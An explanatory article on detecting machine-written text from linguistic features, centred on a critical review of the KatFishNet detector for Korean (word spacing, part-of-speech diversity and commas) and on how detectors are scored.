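# Detecting text written by language models from word spacing, parts of speech and punctuation

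## What does it mean to detect machine text from linguistic features?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and it can write whole passages on request. Machine-text detection means trying to tell, from a passage alone, whether a person or an LLM wrote it. Schools, publishers and website moderators have uses for this, and researchers have built many detectors.

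Some detectors of machine text use linguistic features, which are numbers computed from a text by rules fixed in advance, such as commas per sentence or the share of words that are pronouns. The approach comes from stylometry, the measurement of writing style, which scholars first developed to identify human authors. A researcher picks the features, a program computes them, and a simple statistical model uses them to classify the text as human or machine-written. KatFishNet, a detector for Korean, does this with word spacing, parts of speech and commas. Recent studies of English text have used between 14 and 284 features.

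### From text to verdict

A program first splits the text into sentences, then splits the sentences into words and punctuation marks. A second program, the tagger, labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun, verb or determiner. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) used two free Python packages, NLTK to split the text into sentences and spaCy to label the words. Most recent pipelines are similar. In *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) also built their entry to a detection contest on spaCy.

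The next step is to compute the features. For example, the sentence "The old dog slept, and the cat watched" has one comma and eight words, seven of them distinct, so its share of distinct words (the simplest measure of lexical richness) is 7/8. Its part-of-speech (POS) labels are determiner, adjective, noun, verb, conjunction, determiner, noun, verb. A run of *n* consecutive labels is a POS n-gram. This sentence has seven POS bigrams (*n* = 2), and one of them, noun–verb, occurs twice.

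Real feature lists include much more than this. The 22 features in *Detecting the Machine* (2026) include comma density, the variance of sentence length and the density of hedging words. Pudasaini and colleagues started with 38 features, including the number of errors a grammar checker finds and the ratio by which a compression program shrinks the file, a rough measure of redundancy. A raw count of nouns or names mostly measures how long the text is. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides most of its counts by the number of tokens (words and punctuation marks) in the text.

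The features still have very different scales. A share of distinct words lies between 0 and 1, while the spread of sentence lengths might be 10 words. Standardising fixes this by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training texts only, since otherwise information about the test texts leaks into the detector.

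The last step is the classifier, and the simplest common choice is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the list of standardised feature values, w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each value times its weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that a machine wrote the text. Here is one text run through a three-feature detector, with every number invented:

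| Feature | Value in text | Training mean | Standard deviation | Standardised | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas per sentence | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spread of sentence lengths, in words | 6 | 10 | 4 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

The products add up to 2.6. With b = −0.6 the total is 2.0, and sigmoid(2.0) is about 0.88. The third row shows how a negative weight works: this detector treats varied sentence lengths as a human trait, so unusually even sentences push the score up. One can also ask what the commas contributed. At an average comma rate the total would have been 0.8 and p about 0.69. (Whether 0.88 is really the chance that a machine wrote this text depends on how common machine text is among the texts under examination.)

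To learn the weights, the program takes texts with known labels and searches for the w and b that make those labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) trained this kind of model on 14 features, which leaves 15 numbers to learn. They kept back a fifth of the texts for testing and repeated the procedure ten times on fresh samples. Other classifiers can replace logistic regression. On one benchmark, Pudasaini and colleagues got 94.1% accuracy from logistic regression and 96.6% from a support vector machine, which uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

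### Three families of detector

In a feature-based detector, a person chooses which features to measure, and the data determine only how much weight each one gets. If machine and human texts differ in a way that nobody thought to measure, the detector will miss it however the features are weighted.

A likelihood-based detector uses a language model to score how predictable a text is, based on the probability the model gives each word in view of the words before it. Models tend to write by choosing probable words, so a highly predictable text is suspect. The literature calls such a detector "zero-shot" because it needs labelled examples only to set a threshold. Two current examples are Fast-DetectGPT, which compares the words in the text with the alternatives a model would have produced, and Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two related models. Ideally, the detector would use the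 same model that wrote the text, but this is often impossible. El Attar and colleagues left out an older detector, DetectGPT, because it needs the generating model's own word probabilities, which they could not get for the commercial models in their data. Most users have to use a different model, and *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) reports that these methods get worse when the true source is unknown.

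A fine-tuned neural detector starts from a network that has already learned a language from large amounts of text, such as RoBERTa, and trains it further on labelled human and machine texts. Training adjusts millions of internal weights until the network's output separates the two classes. No one specifies which features to use, so the network may rely on topic, phrasing, formatting or anything else that helps. These detectors usually do very well on texts like those in their training data and less well on new models and subjects. This approach now overlaps a little with stylometry. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a network to represent style itself by making it help to rebuild a human text from a machine paraphrase. The network describes style as a list of numbers, but no individual number corresponds to a named feature such as comma use.

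### How to score a detector

All three families output a score, and turning that score into a verdict requires a threshold. The invented text above counts as machine-written at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a large detector benchmark, for thresholds picked without calibration. One likelihood-based detector flagged 99.3% of human texts as machine-written at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95.

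Four measures recur in this literature, and one example illustrates them all. Suppose a test has 100 human and 100 machine texts. Ninety-five of the human texts score below 0.5, but the other five, perhaps by people with a very regular style, score between 0.8 and 0.9. Ninety of the machine texts score between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other ten score above 0.9.

The false positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly labelled as machine-written. With the threshold at 0.5 it is 5%.

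Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, with each class counted equally. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of texts given that label that belong to the class, and recall, the share of texts in the class that are given the label. Suppose a detector correctly labels all 100 machine texts in a test set but mislabels 5 of the 100 human texts. Precision and recall are 100/105 and 100/100 for the machine class, giving an F1 of 0.976, and 95/95 and 95/100 for the human class, giving 0.974. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.975. Counting the classes equally matters when a test set is unbalanced, because accuracy can hide poor performance on the smaller class. If 900 of 1,000 texts were machine-written, a detector that labeled every text "machine" would have 90% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

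AUROC is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold. For example, with 100 texts of each kind, if the top 10 machine texts each score above all 100 human texts and the other 90 each score above 95 of them, AUROC is (10 × 100 + 90 × 95) / 10,000 = 0.955.

The detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is the share of machine texts caught when the threshold is high enough to flag at most one human text in a hundred. Here the threshold has to exceed the scores of four of the five awkward human texts, which puts it above 0.8. Ninety machine texts score below that, so the detector catches 10%.

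A detector with an AUROC of 0.955 can miss nine in ten machine texts when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of human texts, as a cautious user would want. AUROC averages over all pairs of human and machine texts, so five high-scoring human texts out of 100 lower it only slightly. The 1% threshold, however, depends entirely on where the highest-scoring human texts lie.

Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but catch few machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) reports a case with an AUROC of 0.89 and a detection rate under 20% at this setting. Detection rates at this setting also differ widely between detectors. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) tested five detectors on unedited output from four small open models. Binoculars caught 93.5% and Fast-DetectGPT 91.2%, while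 two older fine-tuned detectors, used without retraining, each caught less than 3%. However, the measure rests on very few texts. Tufts and colleagues used 500 human texts per task, so their 1% threshold depends on the five that score highest.

A detector can also have a high AUROC and a badly placed threshold. The logistic regression of Pudasaini and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.983 but still flagged about 10% of human texts. When El Attar and colleagues tested their detector on kinds of text and model families that were both absent from its training data, AUROC was 0.951 but macro-F1 was only 0.602. The detector still ranked the texts well, but all the scores had shifted relative to the cut-off. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, found the same problem in a fine-tuned network with an AUROC of 0.998. It also tested a public, English-trained detector that flagged 81.4%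 of human passages. That detector's AUROC was 0.292, which means that more often than not it rated human text as more likely to be machine-written than actual machine text.

The usual remedy is to set the threshold on a separate collection of human texts. In the Kazakh study, likelihood-based detectors with thresholds set this way for a 1% false positive rate wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human texts, but they missed much of the machine text.

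### From the Federalist papers to GPT-2

The statistical core of the method is more than sixty years old. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous essays in support of the proposed US Constitution, and it remained disputed whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to settle the question by counting words. Sentence length didn't distinguish the two men, who averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence. Words like "war" were unreliable because their frequency depends on the topic. Function words such as "by", "to" and "upon" worked much better. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while Madison used it about once per six thousand.

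One of their methods used a weighted sum of word rates, the same w·x used in logistic regression. They chose the words and weights using about half of the papers of known authorship and checked the result on the other half, warning that variables chosen because they work well on one set of texts tend to do worse on the next. They concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed papers.

In 2002 John Burrows proposed a measure, now known as Burrows' Delta, for identifying a text's author among many candidates. It takes the most frequent words in a collection, standardises their rates, and adds up the absolute differences between two texts. A smaller total means more similar styles. In *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) introduced two generalisations of Delta and tested them on English, German, French and Russian literature.

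Authorship attribution compares a text with samples from known people. Machine-text detection relies on a looser distinction, between human writers in general and a set of language models that grows every few months. An influential early tool, *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), used word likelihood. It coloured each word of a text by its rank among a language model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. Human text used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as text from GPT-2, then OpenAI's newest model. A classifier using the shares of the four colours reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.63 for one using plain word counts, though the test had only 50 articles from each of six sources. Thirty-five students told real from generated texts 54% of the time without the colours and 72% with them. Gehrmann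 and colleagues noted that a 2008 study had found the opposite pattern, with machine text less predictable than human text, and attributed the reversal to better models.

*Feature-based detection of automated language models* (Fröhling and Zubiaga, 2021) used features designed by hand to catch known flaws in generated text. To detect repetitiveness, it measured how many words and part-of-speech n-grams recur from one sentence to the next. To detect incoherence, it tracked whether the people and things in a text keep appearing as subjects and objects. A small neural network trained on these features recognised output from the smallest GPT-2 model with 89.7% accuracy. When GPT-2 was restricted to the 40 most likely words at each step, with nothing else changed, accuracy fell to 48.7%. AUROC fell to 0.302, which means the detector usually rated human text as more machine-like than GPT-2's. A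 detector trained on the restricted output identified it with 92.7% accuracy.

### The case for hand-designed features

Fröhling and Zubiaga made many of the arguments that people still use for this approach. They presented their detector as a "first line-of-defense" that needs little compute, rather than a replacement for neural detectors.

The main advantage of feature-based detectors is that they do not run a large language model. They also need no access to the model that wrote the text, which is useful when that model is commercial and closed. This second advantage is smaller, because fine-tuned detectors do not need that access either and likelihood-based detectors can use a stand-in model.

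A detector that uses linguistic features needs little computation and can run on an ordinary processor. For comparison, Perrone and Romano had to store the two models behind Fast-DetectGPT at reduced precision to fit them on a 32-gigabyte graphics card. Extracting the features does require a tagger and parser, which are trained programs themselves and have to exist for the language of the text.

A third claim is that such detectors can learn from small datasets because they have so few weights. Fröhling and Zubiaga's detector reached 77.9% accuracy with only 1,604 training texts from GPT-3. It reached 69.2% with 8,000 texts from another model, Grover, so the number of examples was not the main limit on accuracy. Having few weights helps prevent a detector from memorising its training texts, but it doesn't help if those texts are unrepresentative.

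The most important claim for linguistic features is that they let a person inspect the detector's verdict. El Attar and colleagues argue that non-experts find it hard to interpret explanations extracted from black-box classifiers, whereas a teacher or an editor can understand a statement about vocabulary or sentence structure. In logistic regression, each feature's contribution can be calculated directly, as in the table above, but the weights need careful interpretation. Shan and colleagues found that several features with fairly large weights made little difference to accuracy when they scrambled those features' values and retrained the detector. El Attar and colleagues' detector uses 284 overlapping features, so the weight for a single habit of style may be split among several of them, which makes any one weight hard to interpret.

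## What do word spacing, parts of speech and commas reveal in Korean?

Korean writers often leave out spaces that the spelling rules require, and they use fewer commas than writers of English. In *KatFishNet*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected KatFish, the first benchmark for detecting machine-written Korean, and trained separate logistic regressions to detect such text from word spacing, sequences of parts of speech and commas. The comma version beat every existing detector they tried, with an AUROC of 94.9 out of 100 on essays.

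Other researchers have since repeated the experiment and got nearly the same number. The number is hard to interpret, though, because schoolchildren wrote the human essays, the rival detectors were weak, and the five comma measures may all capture nearly the same thing.

### Why Korean spacing is informative

Korean separates words with spaces, but particles and verb endings attach to the word before them, so the text between two spaces, called an eojeol, often includes a particle or ending as well as a word. For example, *nado* ("I too") is one eojeol, made of the word *na* ("I") and the particle *do* ("too").

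The difficulty starts with bound nouns. These are nouns with so little meaning of their own that they always lean on the word in front, such as *su* ("way, possibility") and *geot* ("thing"). They feel like endings, but the rules count them as words. Here is one phrase, meaning "I can do it too", with and without the space:

| Spacing | Korean | Word by word | Eojeols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 나도 할 수 있다 (*nado hal su itda*) | I-too / to-do / way / exists | 4 |
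| Common in practice | 나도 할수 있다 (*nado halsu itda*) | I-too / to-do-way / exists | 3 |

The example comes from a reader's letter to 새국어생활, a Korean-language magazine. The reader thought the version without the space was probably right, but the magazine replied in *국어에 관한 궁금증을 풀어 드립니다* (2007) that Article 42 of the Korean orthography requires a space before a bound noun.

Writers can choose whether to put a space before an auxiliary predicate, which is a verb or adjective that follows another verb and adjusts its meaning, like *boda* ("see") in *meogeo boda* ("try eating"). The standard form has a space, 먹어 보다, but the rules also permit 먹어보다. Korean orthography has several such pairs of preferred and permitted forms. *어문 규정*, a collection of the official language rules, generally follows the preferred spacing, but its editors explain in the introduction that they write "Part 1" as 제1편 instead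 of the preferred 제1 편 for convenience.

Native speakers find Korean word spacing hard. Language Log's *The challenging importance of spacing in Korean* describes a language contest in which the hardest task, even for contestants who otherwise dominate, is to restore the spaces in a text written without them. Some strings are ambiguous without spaces. 金's *ハングルの分かち書き*, a short Japanese article on Korean spacing, gives nine syllables that can mean "I'll go and buy wood tonight" or "I'll go and buy a chestnut tree today", depending on where the spaces go.

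KatFishNet uses three spacing ratios. The first is the share of bound nouns that have a space before them, so a text with spaces before eight of its ten bound nouns has a ratio of 0.8. The second is the same share for bound nouns that follow a numeral, as in 두 명 (*du myeong*, "two people"). The third is the share of auxiliary predicates with a space before them, leaving out one construction in which the rules forbid a space. The bound-noun ratios mostly measure how well a writer follows a rule, while the auxiliary ratio mostly measures a preference, since both spellings are correct. To compute these ratios, the tagger has to recognise a bound noun even where the writer has joined it to the previous word. Park and colleagues list Korean taggers' errors as a limitation of the method.

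### How the detector measures word classes and commas

The part-of-speech features measure diversity. For each length *n*, the program divides the number of distinct POS n-grams in the text by the number of all its POS n-grams. In "The old dog slept, and the cat watched", six of the seven POS bigrams are distinct, so the score is 6/7, or 0.86. A low score means that the writer keeps returning to the same grammatical patterns. Human texts in KatFish had higher average scores than machine texts in nearly every comparison, the exceptions being runs of four and five labels in poems. (A longer text has more chances to repeat itself, so the score also depends on length, and the machine essays were longer.)

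The table shows the values of all five comma measures for an invented sentence of 20 morphemes (the smallest meaningful units of a language) with one comma, after the sixth morpheme.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rate | Share of sentences with at least one comma | 1 |
| Usage rate | Commas divided by morphemes in the sentence | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Relative position | Morphemes before the comma divided by morphemes in the sentence | 6/20 = 0.3 |
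| Segment length | Average length of the pieces that the commas create | (6 + 14)/2 = 10 |
| POS diversity | Distinct pairs of word classes around commas, divided by all such pairs | 1/1 = 1 |

Park and colleagues concluded that language models use more commas than Korean writers do, place them later in the sentence, and put them between a wider range of parts of speech.

The models' heavy comma use is clearest after connective endings, the verb suffixes that join one clause to the next, such as *-go* ("and") or *-jiman* ("but"). A comma followed 19.8% of these endings in the machine essays, against 4.1% in the human essays. The models also tended to put commas after words like *geureona* ("however"), where, according to the Korean guidelines, it is natural to leave the comma out. Park and colleagues suspect that the models carry over English punctuation.

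### The data and the test

KatFish contains 470 human texts and 1,624 machine texts in three genres: argumentative school essays, free-verse poems and research paper abstracts. The machine texts come from GPT-4o, Solar (by the Korean company Upstage), Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. For an essay, the prompt told the model to write as a student at a given level of schooling and gave it the question and one of eleven topics, which ranged from preventing violence (elementary school) to intellectual property (high school). For a poem, the model read a human poem and wrote a new one in the voice of a poet of a given age group. For an abstract, the model read the rest of the paper.

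The detector learned from GPT-4o's texts and 80% of the human texts. Its three tests paired the remaining human texts with the output of Solar, Qwen2 or Llama 3.1, so it never trained on the model it had to recognise. This is an out-of-distribution test in one respect only, because the genres, the prompts and the source of the human writing stayed the same. Park and colleagues repeated it five times and averaged the AUROCs:

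| Genre | Features | Solar | Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Spacing | 86.0 | 80.6 | 71.9 | 79.5 |
| | POS diversity | 92.3 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 83.0 |
| | Commas | 97.6 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 94.9 |
| Poems | Spacing | 71.9 | 65.6 | 43.8 | 60.4 |
| | POS diversity | 39.4 | 79.2 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| | Commas | 62.7 | 93.5 | 63.2 | 73.1 |
| Abstracts | Spacing | 57.7 | 66.9 | 49.4 | 58.0 |
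| | POS diversity | 47.5 | 70.1 | 42.5 | 53.3 |
| | Commas | 79.0 | 77.5 | 70.4 | 75.6 |

Comma features detect generated text best in every genre. All three groups of features work on essays, but on poems and abstracts, word spacing and part-of-speech diversity do little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. The comma average for poems is misleading because it combines a very high score on Qwen2 with two scores in the low 60s.

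Combining the features barely helped. When Park and colleagues averaged the probabilities from all three detectors, AUROC on essays was 93.2, slightly below commas alone, and on abstracts it fell from 75.6 to 68.6. Only poems clearly improved, with commas and spacing together reaching 75.9. The choice of classifier also mattered little. On essays, the comma features scored 93.8 with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and 94.4 with a support vector machine.

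The abstract of the paper gives the headline result as an average AUROC 19.78% higher than that of the best existing method. This is a relative gain. In each genre Park and colleagues took the strongest rival detector and divided the difference by that rival's score:

| Genre | Commas | Best rival | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 94.88 | 81.27 | 13.6 | 16.7% |
| Poems | 73.10 | 66.02 | 7.1 | 10.7% |
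| Abstracts | 75.62 | 57.33 | 18.3 | 31.9% |

The average gain is about 13 percentage points. The relative gain is largest on abstracts, partly because the best competing method was barely better than guessing there.

### Machines against schoolchildren

The essays gave the best results, but they are also the least fair comparison. The human essays came from pupils in elementary, middle and high school, who are still learning Korean spelling and word spacing. The models were instructed to write like pupils, but such an instruction doesn't make a model write like a child. Three specialists in Korean who graded a sample of the texts for the original study noted commas and repetition in the machine essays, and found the writing often too mature for the school level.

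Park and Han, who both worked on KatFishNet, later analysed the marks that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 KatFish essays, six by pupils and 24 by models (*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, 2026). On spelling and related norms, all 72 ratings of machine essays reached the maximum, and the pupils scored 4.7 points lower on average. The pupils' total marks rose by 21.5 points (out of 100) from elementary to high school, while the models' lead shrank from 24.8 points to 8.6. With two pupils per school level, these results are only suggestive. The undergraduates also guessed each essay's source while marking it, which may have influenced their marks. Still, spacing errors very likely become rarer as children grow up.

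So the spacing detector may partly be measuring schooling. If it is, a careful adult would look more like a machine than a ten-year-old does. The paper abstracts, which researchers wrote, offer a rough check, and the spacing AUROC for them was 58.0. The comma signal is also weaker in abstracts. Researchers put a comma after 13.3% of connective endings, three times the rate in the pupils' essays, and the models did so after 28.0%. The models' rate was therefore about twice the human rate in abstracts, compared with nearly five times in essays. Abstracts also differ from essays in length and convention, so schooling may not explain the whole drop. But the figure of 94.9 comes from comparing models with children, and 75.6 is probably the better guide to how well commas distinguish models from educated adults writing formal prose.

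The test sets also contain few human texts. A fifth of the 470 human texts is 94, of which about 38 are poems, since KatFish has 189 human poems, and roughly 56 are essays or abstracts. With 38 human and 189 machine poems, an AUROC near 73 has a standard error of about 4 points, by a standard formula. Repeating the split five times reduces this error somewhat, but every split draws on the same 189 human poems. The 7-point lead over the best rival on poems is therefore much less secure than the 14-point lead on essays. The test sets are also too small to measure performance at a 1% false positive rate, because labelling a single human essay as machine-written would exceed that rate.

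### The rivals were weak

The best competing method on essays and abstracts asks a language model to rewrite the text and measures how much changes, on the theory that a model changes machine text less than human text. It scored 81.3 on essays. Asking the same model directly whether a machine had written the text scored 50.1, no better than guessing. A simple likelihood score was inconsistent, with 83.8 on Solar's essays but 23.9 on Qwen2's, which means that Qwen2's essays usually looked less predictable than the pupils'.

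The fine-tuned neural detector scored only 65.9 on essays. Park and colleagues took a RoBERTa network that other researchers had trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing in English and Chinese, and trained it further on KatFish. This was an odd starting point for a Korean test, so the low score is weak evidence of what neural detectors can do with Korean.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, reran the KatFish test with more methods while introducing KoLING, a Korean benchmark that controls for length and punctuation. They used the same English-and-Chinese network but left its weights alone, and trained only a logistic regression on its internal activations. This scored 94.1 on essays. The network's activations already contained most of the information needed to separate the essays, and the original fine-tuning had somehow failed to use it. (With so few training texts, overfitting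 is a plausible cause.) Binoculars, the likelihood-based detector, did slightly better still:

| Detector, in Kim and Lee's rerun | Essays | Poems | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KatFishNet, commas | 95.6 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| Binoculars | 96.4 | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| Logistic regression on the frozen network | 94.1 | 78.6 | 54.2 |

The table shows that KatFishNet's results replicate to within two points of the originals, although Kim and Lee used a different tagger. But on essays its large advantage disappears, and three very different methods score within about two points of each other. Commas keep a lead over both alternatives only on abstracts.

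### Are there really five comma measures?

Relative position, segment length and POS diversity describe the commas in a sentence, but many Korean sentences have no commas. A program can skip those sentences or record a zero for them. Park and colleagues do not state which they did, and the choice changes what the measures mean.

A text might contain the earlier invented sentence, with its comma 0.3 of the way through, and a second sentence with no comma. If the program skips the second sentence, the average position is still 0.3. If it enters a zero, the average position drops to 0.15 and the average POS diversity drops from 1 to 0.5. Compared with this writer, another who puts a comma at 0.3 in both sentences would then appear to place commas twice as late and between word classes that are twice as varied, when the only difference is that one more sentence has a comma.

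The published averages suggest that sentences without commas were given a POS diversity score of zero. In the human essays, 26.31% of sentences contain a comma and the average POS diversity score is 24.38%. A sentence with exactly one comma has one pair of word classes around it, so its diversity is 100%. If only sentences with commas were averaged, a score of 24% would mean that a typical one had at least four commas, all between the same two word classes. Pupils who use a comma in only a quarter of their sentences are unlikely to write like that. If the other 74% of sentences count as zero, the sentences with commas average 93% (24.38 divided by 26.31), which is about what one would expect if most of them have just one comma.

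This is an inference from a table of averages, and only the program itself could confirm or refute it. If it is right, the same division can be applied to comma position. In the published averages, commas come about twice as late in machine essays as in human ones. Dividing each average by the share of sentences that contain a comma, about 61% in the machine essays, limits the comparison to those sentences. The average position would then be about 0.34 in human essays and 0.29 in machine essays, so when the models use a comma, they place it slightly earlier than people do. This would fit their habit of putting commas after words like "however", which usually open a sentence.

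The AUROC would still be 94.9, since the detector separates the texts equally well whatever its features mean, but the explanation would change. A user who reads that an essay "places its commas late and in varied grammatical contexts" would think there were several independent signs of machine writing, when the only sign may be a large number of sentences with commas. Average segment length also depends heavily on how many sentences have commas, whether a sentence without one counts as zero or as one long segment.

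Park and colleagues also put the disputed finding into prompts. In one experiment, they told Exaone 3.5, a Korean model, that machine texts use more commas, place them later and vary the word classes around them, and asked it to judge texts on that basis. Compared with a plain question, adding this information raised AUROC from 50.0 to 59.5 on poems and from 47.4 to 59.8 on abstracts. On essays, where the comma difference is largest, AUROC fell from 50.1 to 48.8.

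In another experiment, Park and colleagues gave Solar its own texts and the same description, and asked it to revise the texts to look more human. The comma detector's AUROC fell from 97.6 to 90.8 on essays but rose from 62.7 to 75.9 on poems. They take this as evidence that comma use reflects something deep in how models write. A simpler possibility is that Solar followed the instruction poorly, or that part of the instruction was wrong. Comma counts from before and after the revision would help to decide between these explanations, but Park and colleagues don't report them.

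### Japanese, and newer work on poems

Two years before KatFishNet, Zaitsu and Jin (2023) used comma placement and POS bigrams to study machine-written Japanese. Comma counts can at least be computed in both languages, but the Korean spacing ratios depend on Korean spelling rules and have no counterpart in Japanese. Ordinary Japanese is written without spaces because, as 金 explains, the change between Chinese characters and a syllabic script already shows readers where words divide.

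KatFishNet's comma analysis was weakest on poems, and a later study shows that one model, Qwen2, raised its average score there. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (Park, Yu and Kim, 2026) combines KatFish's poems with new ones from four more models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Qwen2's poems end 37.6% of their lines with a comma, as though they were prose broken into lines at each clause. The rate is 3.3% for human poets, 2.4% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Gemini 3. This rate alone separates Qwen2's poems from human poems with an AUROC of 96.9, but the newer models don't share the quirk behind that score.

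Park, Yu and Kim replaced the comma measures with five features of poetic form: the number of words, the variety of line endings, the share of lines that end in a connective, the variation in line length, and the share of characters that are spaces. They kept KatFishNet's design, training the detector on poems by humans and GPT-4o and testing it on poems by other models.

| Model tested | KatFishNet, commas | KatFishNet, commas and spacing | Five form features |
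|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 79.8 |
| Solar | 62.7 | 73.8 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 73.2 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 89.9 |
| EEVE | 75.1 | 79.8 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 59.5 | 64.9 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 71.3 | 96.4 |
| Average | 70.6 | 75.8 | 83.6 |

Commas alone barely help detect text from the two newest models. The form features do better on average, but their best score also depends mostly on a single trait, the share of spaces. Without it, AUROC on GPT-5.2 falls from 96.4 to 74.9, while the share of spaces alone reaches 96.1.

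Park, Yu and Kim describe this feature as a measure of how strictly a writer follows standard spacing, similar in purpose to KatFishNet's ratios. It is much cruder than those ratios because it also depends on word and line length. Short words raise it, since they need more spaces for the same amount of text. A line break takes the place of a space but the formula counts it as an ordinary character, so a human poet with perfect spacing and very short lines would score low. The feature is also hard to change by prompting. When Park, Yu and Kim told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 to imitate human poems in all five respects, including looser spacing, the average share of spaces only moved from 0.243 to 0.236, against 0.189 in the human poems. The other features for which they report a shift moved at least 72% of the way to the human average, and the detector's AUROC fell to 84.3 on GPT-5.2 and 57.7 on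 Gemini 3.

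## How do sequences of parts of speech separate machine from human text?

KatFishNet reduces part-of-speech n-grams to one diversity score per text, while several recent detectors for English record how often each n-gram occurs, which gives thousands of separate features. This second approach has reached 98% accuracy on ten-sentence encyclopaedia entries, but a detector that used it came 15th out of 24 in an open contest with more varied texts.

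The grammatical differences behind these results are fairly consistent for chat models. These models use more nouns and fewer pronouns than people do, and they overuse a few constructions, such as clauses built on an *-ing* verb. Much of the difference seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Counting bigrams by hand

Here are two invented sentences, with the labels that a tagger should give them:

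- "The tired nurse closed the heavy door": determiner, adjective, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun.
- "She left early because he called twice": pronoun, verb, adverb, conjunction, pronoun, verb, adverb.

Each sentence has seven words and therefore six bigrams:

| Bigram | "The tired nurse…" | "She left early…" |
|---|---|---|
| determiner–adjective | 2 | 0 |
| adjective–noun | 2 | 0 |
| noun–verb | 1 | 0 |
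| verb–determiner | 1 | 0 |
| pronoun–verb | 0 | 2 |
| verb–adverb | 0 | 2 |
| adverb–conjunction | 0 | 1 |
| conjunction–pronoun | 0 | 1 |

Each sentence has six part-of-speech bigrams, four of them distinct, so both have a diversity score of 4/6, or 0.67, even though they share no bigrams. A detector cannot tell the sentences apart from the diversity score alone, but it can easily do so from the frequency of each bigram, because determiner–adjective makes up a third of the bigrams in one sentence and does not occur in the other.

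Counting sequences of parts of speech produces a very long list of features. With the standard set of 17 word classes, there are 289 possible bigrams, 4,913 trigrams and 83,521 runs of four. Most of these sequences never occur in a text of a few hundred words, and many others occur once by chance. Detector designers therefore keep only the most frequent sequences and train on a lot of text.

### Why longer texts get lower diversity scores

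A text with 1,000 part-of-speech bigrams can have at most 289 distinct ones, so its diversity score cannot exceed 0.289, whoever wrote it, while a single sentence can easily score 1.

The effect starts well before that ceiling. Imagine a writer who has 100 bigrams at their disposal and picks among them at random. In a text with N bigrams, the expected number of distinct ones is 100 × (1 − 0.99^N), which gives:

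| Bigrams in the text | Expected distinct bigrams | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 98.2 | 0.25 |

Real writers use some patterns much more than others, so the exact numbers will differ, but the score still falls with length. If the machine texts in a dataset are twice as long as the human ones, they will look more repetitive even if the grammar is the same. The score is already a count divided by length, but this doesn't correct the problem because the count levels off while the length keeps growing.

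One remedy is to cut every text into windows of, say, 100 bigrams, score each window and average the results. The writer in the table then scores about 0.63 at any length of 100 bigrams or more. But this only measures repetition within a window, so it misses a pattern that recurs once a page. The other remedy is to match lengths, either by shortening the longer texts or by comparing only texts of similar length. This discards data, but it works for any feature.

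Length also affects research on syntactic templates, which are part-of-speech sequences that recur across many texts from one source. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a seven-label template. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to summarise film reviews, news articles and medical studies, then found the 100 most common templates in each collection of summaries. For film reviews, 98.2% of GPT-4o's summaries contained at least one six-label template, compared with 46.4% of the human summaries.

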